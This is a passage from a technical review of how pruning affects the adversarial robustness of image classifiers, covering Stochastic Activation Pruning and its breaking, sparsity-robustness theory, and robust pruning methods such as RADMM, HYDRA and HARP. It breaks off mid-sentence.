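The main proposal of Dhillon and colleagues, Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), removes activations, which are the outputs of neurons, and leaves the weights alone. It makes a new random choice of which activations to remove each time the network processes an image, so the network doesn't get smaller. The idea comes from game theory. If the defender chooses at random among many versions of the network, the attacker can't prepare for a particular one.

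Suppose a layer has m activations h₁ to hₘ. SAP gives each a probability in proportion to its absolute size:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

It then draws r activations with these probabilities, and may draw the same one several times. An activation survives if SAP draws it at least once, which happens with probability

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

SAP sets the other activations to zero and divides each survivor by its own qⱼ. The average over many draws is therefore qⱼ × hⱼ/qⱼ = hⱼ, the original value. For example, if a layer has four activations and SAP makes four draws, the numbers are:

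| Activation | Probability per draw | Probability of survival | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.91 |

Large activations usually survive, which is why SAP works on a network that is already trained. Using fewer draws adds randomness but lowers accuracy on clean inputs, while with many draws nearly every activation survives and the network behaves as it did before. Dhillon and colleagues mostly used as many draws as the layer has activations, as in the example, and averaged the network's outputs over several runs.

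A related method, defensive dropout, removes neurons at random regardless of the size of their outputs. According to *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), it does so during both training and use, possibly at different rates. Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout, random noise in the weights or activations, and random pruning of the weights gave their networks no additional robustness. They could not explain why SAP worked when these methods did not.

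The claimed gains were large. Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with small repeated gradient steps, each of one level on the 0–255 scale. To deal with the randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step. They also transferred attacks from the ordinary network. The resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

| Budget | Ordinary network | SAP, direct attack | SAP, transferred attack |
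|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

At 4/255, accuracy under direct attack is 31.0% without SAP and 76.7% with it. A transferred attack lowers SAP's accuracy to 50.8%, so the direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples. Dhillon and colleagues recognised that gradients through SAP were noisy and computationally demanding. In their FGSM tests, averaging over more draws lowered accuracy further, and a version with 1,000 draws took about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors. The iterative attack was also very short, taking only four steps of one level each at the largest budget in the table.

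Without an attack, SAP lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.5 points. It also lowered the scores of game-playing networks on six Atari games by 4.5% to 65.8%, though it usually raised their scores under attack.

### How the defence failed

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP, among other defences, in 2018, using PGD with gradients averaged over the randomness. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that this reduced SAP's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

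That result rested on a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the attackers had rebuilt SAP without averaging its outputs over several runs. Dhillon was the first author of the defence, and Carlini had written the rebuilt code. Without the averaging, SAP reached its reported clean accuracy of about 83% only if it made twice as many draws as it should, which left less randomness and weakened the defence. In the example above, eight draws instead of four would raise the smallest activation's chance of survival from 34% to 57%.

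The original attack failed against the correct version, which averages 100 runs. Even after more than 10,000 gradient steps, it pushed fewer than half of the images into a class chosen by the attacker. Examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded on 70%. Their higher success rate again pointed to gradient masking and suggested a better attack.

Dhillon and Carlini then used a different network for each half of the attack step. They ran the image forwards through SAP, with its random removals, and computed the gradient backwards through the ordinary network. The resulting gradient is free of the noise from random removals and, though not exactly right for either network, is close enough to show which way to change the image. Under this attack, SAP's accuracy at 0.031 fell to 0.1%.

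Dhillon and Carlini warn that such mismatched gradients often make an attack less effective. This attack worked because SAP is applied to a trained network and behaves much like that network on average. The original network's adversarial examples remained, and random pruning had only made them harder to find with the usual gradient.

### An ordinary network at the usual budget

The 0.1% for SAP is the clearest result at 8/255, the budget researchers usually use to judge defences on CIFAR-10. Fixed pruning has had less thorough tests at this budget, but the available figures are also low. In the PACS experiment, the 80%-sparse network had 12.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD on familiar styles, below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. On unfamiliar styles it had 4.1%, slightly below the dense network's 4.4%. On OfficeHome, the sparse network had 4.1% on familiar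 styles and 2.3% on unfamiliar ones. The attack was short, and a stronger one could only lower these figures.

By comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The datasets and networks differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pruning half of an ordinary network's weights may not make it easier to fool, and may even add a few points of accuracy against small perturbations, but nothing in these experiments suggests that pruning can replace adversarial training.

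## Why would removing weights make a network more or less robust?

How far an attacker must change an input to alter the prediction depends on the margin between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival, and on how quickly changes to the input can reduce that margin. Pruning affects both, so it can make a network more or less robust.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes is a single unit that chooses the class by the sign of its weighted sum. The size of that sum, |w · x|, is the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an attacker who may change each input value by ε can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The attacker can therefore flip the decision once ε exceeds |w · x| / ‖w‖₁.

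Suppose the weights are (2, 1, 0.2, 0.2) and pruning removes the two small ones. The sum of absolute weights falls from 3.4 to 3.0.

| Input | Margin before | ε needed before | Margin after | ε needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

On the first input, the two small weights cancel out. They add nothing to the margin but give the attacker two more values to exploit, so removing them helps. On the second input, they supply 0.4 of the 0.7 margin, and removing them hurts the defender more than the attacker. In general, pruning helps an input if the removed weights supply a smaller share of its margin than of ‖w‖₁ (12% here). The smallest-weight rule ignores the inputs, so it can't distinguish these cases.

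Under an ℓ2 limit, the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) replaces ‖w‖₁. Pruning shortens it by less than 1%, from 2.25 to 2.24, because small weights contribute very little once squared. The defender therefore gains almost nothing to offset any lost margin. This may explain why sparsity helped the linear classifiers of Guo and colleagues against FGSM but not against ℓ2 attacks.

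Guo and colleagues also proved a result about accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has accuracy t on each, its accuracy under FGSM is at most

(t/2) · w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified inputs in each class. A smaller ‖w‖₁ raises this ceiling. But a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, and pruning can also shrink the numerator.

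### Bounds for networks

In a network, the counterpart of ‖w‖₁ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. Suppose the predicted class y leads class k by g_y(x) − g_k(x), and this lead has Lipschitz constant L_k in some neighbourhood of x. Then no change δ within that neighbourhood can alter the prediction if

‖δ‖ ≤ (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / L_k for every other class k

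Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, limit L_k by a product over the layers:

L_k ≤ ‖w_y − w_k‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_{d−1}‖

Here W₁ to W_{d−1} are the hidden-layer weights, and w_y and w_k are the final-layer weights for the two classes. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the norm of a hidden layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. Setting a weight to zero can lower that sum but never raise it, which is the core of the argument that sparsity helps. The journal version, by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022), has the same title, and reviews cite the work under either name.

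However, the bound can fall while the network becomes more sensitive. Suppose two neurons both output x when the input x is positive, and the network's score is the first output minus 0.9 times the second, or 0.1x. Removing the weight with the smaller magnitude, −0.9, makes the score x, which changes ten times as fast. The bound still falls from 1.9 to 1, because it adds up absolute weights and so doesn't account for the two outputs partly cancelling.

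The bound on L_k also leaves out the margin. Halving every weight in a ReLU network without biases (ReLU is the usual non-linear function, which turns negative values into zero) lowers the bound steeply, but it also shrinks the margin and the true sensitivity by the same factor, so every adversarial example still works. Wang and colleagues also suggest reading the norm as a count of the non-zero weights, but their theorem covers only the norms for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so it doesn't show that the number of weights matters in itself.

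Guo and colleagues tie their bound to sparsity directly. They suppose that each weight in layer j disappears independently with probability αⱼ, and prove that the average Lipschitz constant is at most

c · (1 − η)

where c depends on the original weights and η grows with every αⱼ. Unlike their experiments, this describes random removal with no retraining. The guaranteed reduction is also tiny for layers of ordinary width. In their proof sketch, η comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer falls silent, and a neuron counts as silent only if each of its inputs has been cut or comes from another silent neuron. At 90% sparsity, a neuron with 100 inputs loses all of them with a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and the whole layer would have to fall silent at once. The theorem therefore can't explain gains at moderate sparsity.

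Wang and colleagues offer experimental support with a method they call inverse weights inheritance. They found a sparse subnetwork, trained it adversarially, put its weights back into the full network and continued training. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, starting from a subnetwork at 80% sparsity raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 50.3% under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255. For VGG16, it rose from 44.7% to 47.4%. The resulting networks had more weights near zero than normally trained ones, as the theory would suggest. But they were full-sized, so the gain didn't come from having fewer weights. It may have come from the different training schedule. Wang and colleagues also tried to make the large networks sparse with an extra training penalty, but this failed. If weights near zero were enough to make a network robust, the penalty should have helped too.

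Pruning may also improve robustness by reducing overfitting. Adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that imposing sparsity during adversarial training narrows this gap considerably. A network with fewer free weights has less capacity to memorise the adversarial examples it trains on.

### The need for capacity

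Mądry and colleagues found that robust training needs more capacity, which suggests that removing weights could make a network less robust. In their MNIST experiments, the smallest networks classified ordinary images well after ordinary training, but predicted the same class for every image after training against PGD.

If capacity is the limiting factor, pruning should do more harm to a network with little spare capacity. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. They removed the smallest 90% of weights across the whole of each adversarially trained network, then retrained it adversarially. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18's robust accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.1%. DenseNet-BC, a much smaller network, fell from 44.3% to 36.9%, and its clean accuracy fell by 11 points.

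Timpl (2022), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, separated the effects of capacity and sparsity by making networks wider and deeper as they became sparser. Up to a certain sparsity, these networks matched and often outperformed the dense originals, including on adversarial examples. Timpl concludes that compressed networks rapidly lose robustness because of reduced capacity, not sparsity. At very high sparsity, accuracy and robustness fell together because the layers were too loosely connected.

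Bubeck and Sellke gave the capacity argument a mathematical form in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a function with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values. Under their assumptions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

√(nd / p)

Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit n training examples, but a smooth fit takes about nd, where d is the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Removing 90% of a network's weights raises the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

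The assumptions limit how much this implies for pruning:

- The labels must contain noise, and the function must fit them more closely than that noise allows without memorisation. A network that doesn't memorise noisy labels can escape the law.
- The inputs must come from a distribution, or a mixture of a limited number of distributions, that satisfies isoperimetry. This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian noise. Images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the number of parameters needed.
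- The parameters must have bounded size, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. This rules out schemes that hide a large amount of data in a single very precise parameter.

The law also concerns the function's steepest point, which may be far from any real image. It gives a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with more than nd parameters may still be fragile.

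### Sensitivity in a few directions

Even if a network keeps enough capacity, pruning can make a layer stretch some input changes much more than others. Suppose a layer has two neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −0.9). It stretches any change to its input by a factor between 1.33 and 1.43, depending on the direction. If pruning removes the smallest weight, −0.9, the range becomes 0.62 to 1.62. The layer has less total weight, but an ℓ2 attacker who chooses the best direction can now change its output more.

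The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch, rises here from 1.1 to 2.6. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) connects this ratio to the sharp loss of robustness at extreme sparsity. Removing single weights can leave whole rows or columns of a weight matrix as all zeros, so input changes in some directions no longer affect the layer's output. Robustness then drops even though the usual bound continues to fall.

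Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, develop a broader theory. They call a list of numbers compressible if keeping only its k largest entries loses little. The relative error r is the size of the removed entries divided by the size of the whole list. They apply this definition to two properties of a layer:

- Neuron compressibility uses the sum of absolute weights entering each neuron. If a few neurons have most of the weight, pruning can delete the others cheaply.
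- Spectral compressibility uses the layer's singular values, the factors by which it stretches changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few are much larger than the rest, a simpler matrix of lower rank can replace the layer.

The spread β measures how unequal the kept entries are. It is zero if the largest and k-th largest entries are equal, and approaches one as the gap between them grows. The table compares three four-neuron layers, each with a total weight of 14, when pruning keeps two neurons in each.

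| Weight entering each neuron | Relative error r | Spread β | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 50% | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6, 6, 1, 1 | 14% | 0 | 6 |
| 10, 2, 1, 1 | 14% | 0.8 | 10 |

The largest entry is the layer's sensitivity under an ℓ∞ limit. The last two layers are easier to prune than the first and also more sensitive. The first step of Barsbey and colleagues' bound expresses this as

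largest entry ≤ (1 − r) / (1 − β) × total / k

For the three layers this gives 3.5, 6 and 30, so it is exact for the first two and three times too high for the third. They then replace the total with a measure of the overall size of the weights and multiply the results across all layers. An extra factor corrects for the fact that one layer may amplify a direction that has no effect on the next layer's output. For a two-class network, the average loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus the attack budget multiplied by this product and by the norm of the final layer.

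On a small two-class version of MNIST, the bound was about ten times the measured increase in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947 across networks of differing spectral compressibility. The bound is therefore useful for predicting which networks will have a larger increase in loss, but not how large the increase will be.

In most of their experiments, they made networks compressible during training and attacked them without pruning. In one, they fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer, a vision transformer, on photographs of house numbers, using a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. They then attacked it with an improved version of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

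| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.01 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes while robust accuracy falls by 30 points. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and under adversarial training. It also appeared with AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain it.

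Barsbey and colleagues also checked whether attackers use the sensitive directions by comparing 100 adversarial perturbations on an ordinary network and on a spectrally compressible one. The perturbations were spread over all 20 leading directions on the ordinary network but concentrated on a few on the compressible one. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, which are single perturbations that work on many images. Enlarging all the weights made networks less robust but didn't have this effect, which supports the idea that compressibility creates shared weak directions.

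In theory, not every kind of sparsity reduces robustness. If the sum of squared weights entering a neuron stays fixed, concentrating it in fewer weights lowers the sum of absolute weights. For example, four weights of 0.5 and a single weight of 1 have the same sum of squares, but their absolute sums are 2 and 1. In the experiments, a penalty favouring sparsity among individual weights offset the harm of neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm of spectral compressibility under ℓ2 attacks. This agrees with the linear case, where removing small weights can help against an ℓ∞ attacker but hardly affects an ℓ2 one.

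### Pruned after training or trained small

The capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues apply most directly to networks that are small from the start of training. They show that robust training fails in a small network. This could be because no robust set of weights exists at that size or because training doesn't find it. Pruning after training avoids much of the second problem, because training the large network has already produced useful weights. Wang and colleagues found that weights kept from the large network almost always gave better results than random starting weights in networks of the same structure, except when pruning removed a fixed share of filters from every layer. Pavlitska and colleagues cite two studies in which pruned networks were significantly more robust than compact networks of comparable size.

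The law of robustness applies to both, since it limits every function with p parameters regardless of how it was trained. A pruned network has some extra freedom because the data can influence which weights are kept, but this changes the parameter count in the law by only a logarithmic factor.

The linear example and Guo and colleagues' theorem cover the case where some weights are deleted and the rest stay fixed. They apply to a network pruned after training, but only until fine-tuning changes the remaining weights. They don't apply to a network that was small from the start of training, because it has no earlier set of weights to compare with.

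Barsbey and colleagues' theory applies to any trained network, but it doesn't imply that deleting neurons makes a network vulnerable. Deleting the two smallest neurons from the layer (10, 2, 1, 1) leaves the largest entry at 10, so the pruned layer keeps the sensitivity it already had. The danger comes from training a network to be easy to prune. In their test on an adversarially trained ResNet18, the compressible version kept more of its accuracy and robustness as pruning increased, but it never matched the unpruned ordinary version.

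Fine-tuning is a further risk for networks pruned after training. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and then fine-tuned it, robustness declined much faster than clean accuracy as pruning increased, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial. Two existing methods, HARP and SR-GKP, seem to avoid some of this imbalance, although neither was designed to. Both produced networks with lower layer norms than simpler pruning did, even though SR-GKP uses no adversarial training.

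## How is a robustly trained network pruned without losing its robustness?

The simplest method is to remove the smallest weights of an adversarially trained network and continue adversarial training with the rest. When Wang, Liao and colleagues did this to ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy fell by about two points. The loss grows quickly at higher sparsity. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) also removed the smallest weights from a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell from 51.9% to 47.7% at 90% sparsity and to 34.1% at 99%. Most later methods also train, prune and then fine-tune, but try to find a better set of weights to remove.

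### Alternating between training and pruning

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that an adversarially trained VGG16 had fewer weights near zero than an ordinary one, so removing the smallest weights takes away more of the network. Their method, now usually called RADMM, pushes the weights towards the required sparsity before removing any.

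It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which suits problems with two requirements that are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. Gradient descent can lower the adversarial loss, and deleting the smallest weights makes a network sparse, but no gradient step does both. ADMM therefore keeps two copies of the weights, a dense copy θ and a sparse copy z, and a running total u of the differences between them. Each round has three steps:

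Train: θ ← the weights that minimise Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖²

Project: z ← θ + u, with all but the k largest entries in each layer set to zero

Update: u ← u + θ − z

The training step is adversarial training with a penalty, scaled by ρ, for weights that differ from the sparse copy. In practice, training stops after some gradient steps, before reaching the exact minimum. The projection has an exact solution that takes almost no time to compute.

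Suppose a layer may keep two of its four weights, A = 0.9, B = −0.5, C = 0.3 and D = 0.1. In the first round u is zero, so the sparse copy keeps A and B, and u then records the differences, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. In the next training step, the penalty pushes C towards zero twice as hard as it would without u. If the adversarial loss still holds C at 0.3, C's entry in θ + u is now 0.6, which is larger in absolute value than B's −0.5, so the sparse copy keeps C and drops B. From then on, the penalty enlarges C and shrinks B. RADMM still removes the smallest weights at the end, but by then the adversarial loss has influenced which weights are small.

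Ye and colleagues pruned whole filters from a ResNet on CIFAR-10, removing the same share from every layer, and measured accuracy under PGD.

| Filters kept in each layer | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.7 | 49.3 |
| 1/2 | 81.8 | 48.0 |
| 1/4 | 78.9 | 47.2 |
| 1/8 | 71.8 | 42.9 |
| 1/16 | 64.2 | 38.0 |

Keeping a quarter of the filters leaves about a sixteenth of the weights, because each filter also has fewer input channels. Pruning the network to that size lowered its robust accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing individual weights worked even better. The pruned networks also had higher robust accuracy than small networks that Ye and colleagues trained adversarially from scratch.

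### Pruning without adversarial examples

RADMM runs a PGD attack in every training step. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang et al., 2022) says that adversarial training usually takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Someone who wants to fit a downloaded robust network onto a small device may not have the computing power for adversarial training. The paper's method, PwoA, keeps the ADMM solver but replaces the adversarial loss with one that needs only unaltered images.

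PwoA uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. The original robust network is the teacher T, and the network being pruned is the student h. The loss compares their class probabilities on each image:

τ² · average over x of KL(h^τ(x), T^τ(x))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are equal. The temperature τ divides the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. For example, scores of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at τ = 1, but 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at τ = 4. A higher temperature gives more weight to the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes. Unlike the correct label alone, these probabilities contain some information about how close the image is to each class boundary. Jian and colleagues left out the usual classification loss because it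 didn't help robustness.

They also added a term that makes the layers less sensitive to the input:

λₓ · Σ over l of HSIC(X, Zₗ) − λ_y · Σ over l of HSIC(Y, Zₗ)

X stands for the images, Y for their labels and Zₗ for the outputs of layer l. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. HSIC(X, Zₗ) is large if similar images in a batch tend to produce similar outputs at layer l. Lowering it reduces the influence of small changes to the image, while raising HSIC(Y, Zₗ) keeps the layer from discarding information that distinguishes the classes.

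Jian and colleagues pruned five publicly available robust networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report robustness comparable to or better than that of adversarial pruning methods, including RADMM and HYDRA, which needed four to seven times as much training time for similar robustness. When they pruned half the weights of a large CIFAR-100 network using unaltered images and without the new loss, the network lost all its robustness under AutoAttack.

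The saving depends on the teacher having already been adversarially trained. PwoA's loss also doesn't directly measure the student's predictions on altered images, so each student network has to be tested to see whether it has kept the teacher's robustness.

### Learning a score for each weight

Sehwag and colleagues objected that RADMM still relies on a rule of thumb from ordinary pruning. They wanted the adversarial loss to choose the mask directly. In their method, HYDRA, the trained weights θ stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts one importance score per weight:

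min over s of Σᵢ ( max over δᵢ of L(θ ⊙ M(s), xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) )

In each layer, the mask M(s) keeps the k weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. After pruning, the remaining weights go through adversarial fine-tuning as usual.

The scores can change gradually, but the mask still changes in jumps. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves the mask as it was, so the loss doesn't change. By the chain rule, the gradient for a score is

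∂L/∂s = ∂L/∂θ̂ · ∂θ̂/∂m · ∂m/∂s

where θ̂ = θ ⊙ m is the masked weight. The factor ∂m/∂s is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would never change a score. HYDRA therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the network's output with the real mask of zeros and ones but sets ∂m/∂s to 1 when it computes the gradient. Since ∂θ̂/∂m is just θ, what remains is

∂L/∂s ≈ ∂L/∂θ̂ · θ

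The four weights from the RADMM example show how this changes a mask. For simplicity, the scores start at the absolute values of the weights. The step size is 0.5, and the layer again keeps two weights.

| Weight | Value | Score before | Gradient on masked weight | Gradient on score | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
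| C | 0.3 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The mask initially keeps weights A and B but ends up keeping A and C. C starts with a masked value of zero, and its gradient of −1 means that raising this value would lower the loss. Restoring C would raise the value by 0.3 and so lower the loss by about 0.3. Removing B would change its masked value from −0.5 to zero and lower the loss by about 0.2. The score gradients therefore estimate how each mask entry affects the loss. Removed weights also have score gradients, so they can return.

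Gradient-based pruning scores are only rough estimates of how deleting a weight would change the loss. Each score extrapolates from the slope of the loss at the current mask to a change as large as deleting the whole weight. The scores are also estimated for each weight separately, although two weights may be safe to remove individually but not together.

The starting scores matter a great deal. HYDRA makes them proportional to the trained weights, so the search begins close to the rule of pruning the smallest weights. Sehwag and colleagues also tried four standard kinds of random starting scores on VGG16. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, in percent.

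| Choice of mask | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Learned scores, best random start | 45.2 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| Learned scores, start proportional to weights | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

At 90% and 95% sparsity, learned scores that started from random values did worse than the smallest-weight rule. HYDRA is therefore better understood as a correction to that rule than as a replacement. Consistent with this, its masks usually removed the very smallest weights but kept some modest ones while removing larger ones.

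HYDRA's gains were greatest at high sparsity. WideResNet-28-4, another convolutional network, had a robust accuracy of 57.2% before pruning. At 99% sparsity, its robust accuracy was 47.3% with HYDRA and 36.1% with the smallest-weight rule. HYDRA also beat RADMM on VGG16, by 0.7 points at 90% sparsity and 3.8 at 99%, when both used the same original network and training. Sehwag and colleagues learned the scores in 20 passes through the training images, which made the whole procedure take only about 10% longer than with the smallest-weight rule. They tested the pruned networks with longer PGD attacks and an ensemble of attacks, some of them gradient-free, and saw no sign of gradient masking.

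One experiment by Sehwag and colleagues bears on whether pruning alone can make a network robust. They took a VGG16 that had only ordinary training and no robust accuracy under PGD, and used HYDRA to remove half of its weights without any fine-tuning. The resulting subnetwork had a robust accuracy of 43.5%. The remaining weights were unchanged, but the pruning mask had been chosen by minimising the loss on adversarial examples. This amounts to adversarial training of the mask, so the result doesn't support the claim that ordinary pruning rules confer robustness.

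### Learning how much to remove from each layer

RADMM and HYDRA remove the same share of weights from every layer, which can ruin a small layer. The first layer of the VGG16 used for CIFAR-10 has 1,728 weights, and at 99.9% sparsity it would keep about two of them.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, therefore learn the layers' shares as well as the scores. Their method, HARP, minimises

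Σᵢ ( max over δᵢ of L(θ ⊙ M, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ) + γ · L_hw

over the scores S and one number rₗ for each layer. L_hw is a penalty for keeping too many weights:

L_hw = max( weights kept / (a · all weights) − 1, 0 )

where a is the share of weights that the whole network may keep. If the target is 1% and the network still has 10% of its weights, the penalty is 10 − 1 = 9. Once the network reaches the target, the penalty is zero, so HARP has no incentive to prune further.

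The share that layer l keeps is

aₗ = (1 − a_min) · sigmoid(rₗ) + a_min, with a_min = 0.1 · a

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can move rₗ freely while aₗ stays between a_min and 1. The lower limit prevents the layer collapse that Tanaka and colleagues described. At a target of 1%, every layer keeps at least 0.1% of its weights. HARP ranks the weights in each layer by score, keeps the top share aₗ, and uses the straight-through estimator for both the scores and rₗ. If restoring weights to a layer would on balance lower the adversarial loss, the layer's share grows and the penalty forces cuts in other layers.

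HARP raises γ, the weight it gives to pruning, in small steps. The adversarial loss dominates at first, and pruning gains influence until the network reaches its pruning target. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the network never reached the target with very small steps, while large steps left less room for improvement.

They also tested how much each part contributes by learning only the layer shares or only the scores. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, in percent, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

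| What HARP learns | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer shares only | 76.4 / 46.6 | 41.7 / 27.5 |
| Scores only | 72.1 / 43.7 | 57.7 / 35.9 |
| Both | 80.3 / 50.4 | 64.0 / 39.4 |

At 99% sparsity, the layer shares matter more than the scores. Another experiment suggests that HARP doesn't need to learn these shares. LAMP, a method from ordinary pruning, calculates each layer's share from the sizes of its weights. With LAMP's shares, HYDRA's robust accuracy on ResNet18 at 99% sparsity rose from 45.8% to 50.1%, almost level with HARP, and RADMM's rose from 42.3% to 48.3%. HARP's lead was clearer at 99.9% sparsity. On ImageNet, however, LAMP's shares made HYDRA worse, so a fixed rule isn't always a safe substitute for learning the shares.

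Zhao and Wressnegger's main claim is that HARP can remove 99% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained ResNet18 had a robust accuracy of 45.3% before pruning and 45.6% afterwards, while its clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.1%. With HYDRA, robust accuracy at the same sparsity was 40.9%. At 99.9% sparsity, it was 34.3% with HARP and 24.0% with HYDRA.

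HARP preserves robustness better in some settings than in others. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's predictions on altered and unaltered images. A ResNet18 trained this way started with a higher robust accuracy, 49.5%, which fell to 45.5% when HARP pruned it to 99% sparsity. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, a ResNet50's robust accuracy fell from 28.8% to 22.6% at 90% sparsity and to 11.2% at 99%.

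The choice of attack can change which pruning method appears more robust. On a ResNet18 trained with TRADES on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and pruned to 99% sparsity, HARP had higher accuracy than HYDRA under ten-step PGD (57.8% versus 49.1%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (36.4% versus 40.7%).

### Computing the scores from curvature

Scores can also be calculated from the trained network instead of found by a search. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (MAD; Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) estimates each weight's adversarial saliency, which is how much robustness depends on that weight, and removes the weights with the lowest saliency.

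The mathematics behind such estimates is older than MAD. Near the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of removing a weight depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves. If hᵢ is the second derivative of the adversarial loss with respect to weight θᵢ, removing that weight alone raises the loss by about

½ · hᵢ · θᵢ²

Removing a weight of 0.9 with a curvature of 1 would raise the loss by about 0.41, while removing a weight of 0.3 with a curvature of 10 would raise it by 0.45, so the smaller weight is more important. This formula leaves out interactions between weights. Including them requires a second derivative for every pair, or a trillion numbers for a million weights. MAD uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's table of second derivatives from two much smaller tables.

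Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARP with the published results for MAD because they couldn't fully reproduce them. At 90% sparsity the two methods were about equally robust. On a VGG16 for CIFAR-10, MAD had a robust accuracy of 51.8% under ten-step PGD and HARP 50.9%, both slightly above the unpruned network's 50.2%. At 99% MAD fell far behind, and HARP was about as robust with a tenth as many weights. Because ten-step PGD is a weak attack and MAD's results are difficult to reproduce, it is hard to say how well MAD preserves robustness.

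### Making the mask less sensitive to small score changes

The most recent refinement, *S2AP* (2025), applies to methods that learn their scores. In the HYDRA example, C overtook B by 0.05, and a slightly different batch of images could have reversed the order. A real layer may have millions of scores, many of them close to the cutoff, so a small update can swap many kept weights for pruned ones at once. *S2AP* proposes searching for scores where such swaps do little damage.

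The method changes the problem to

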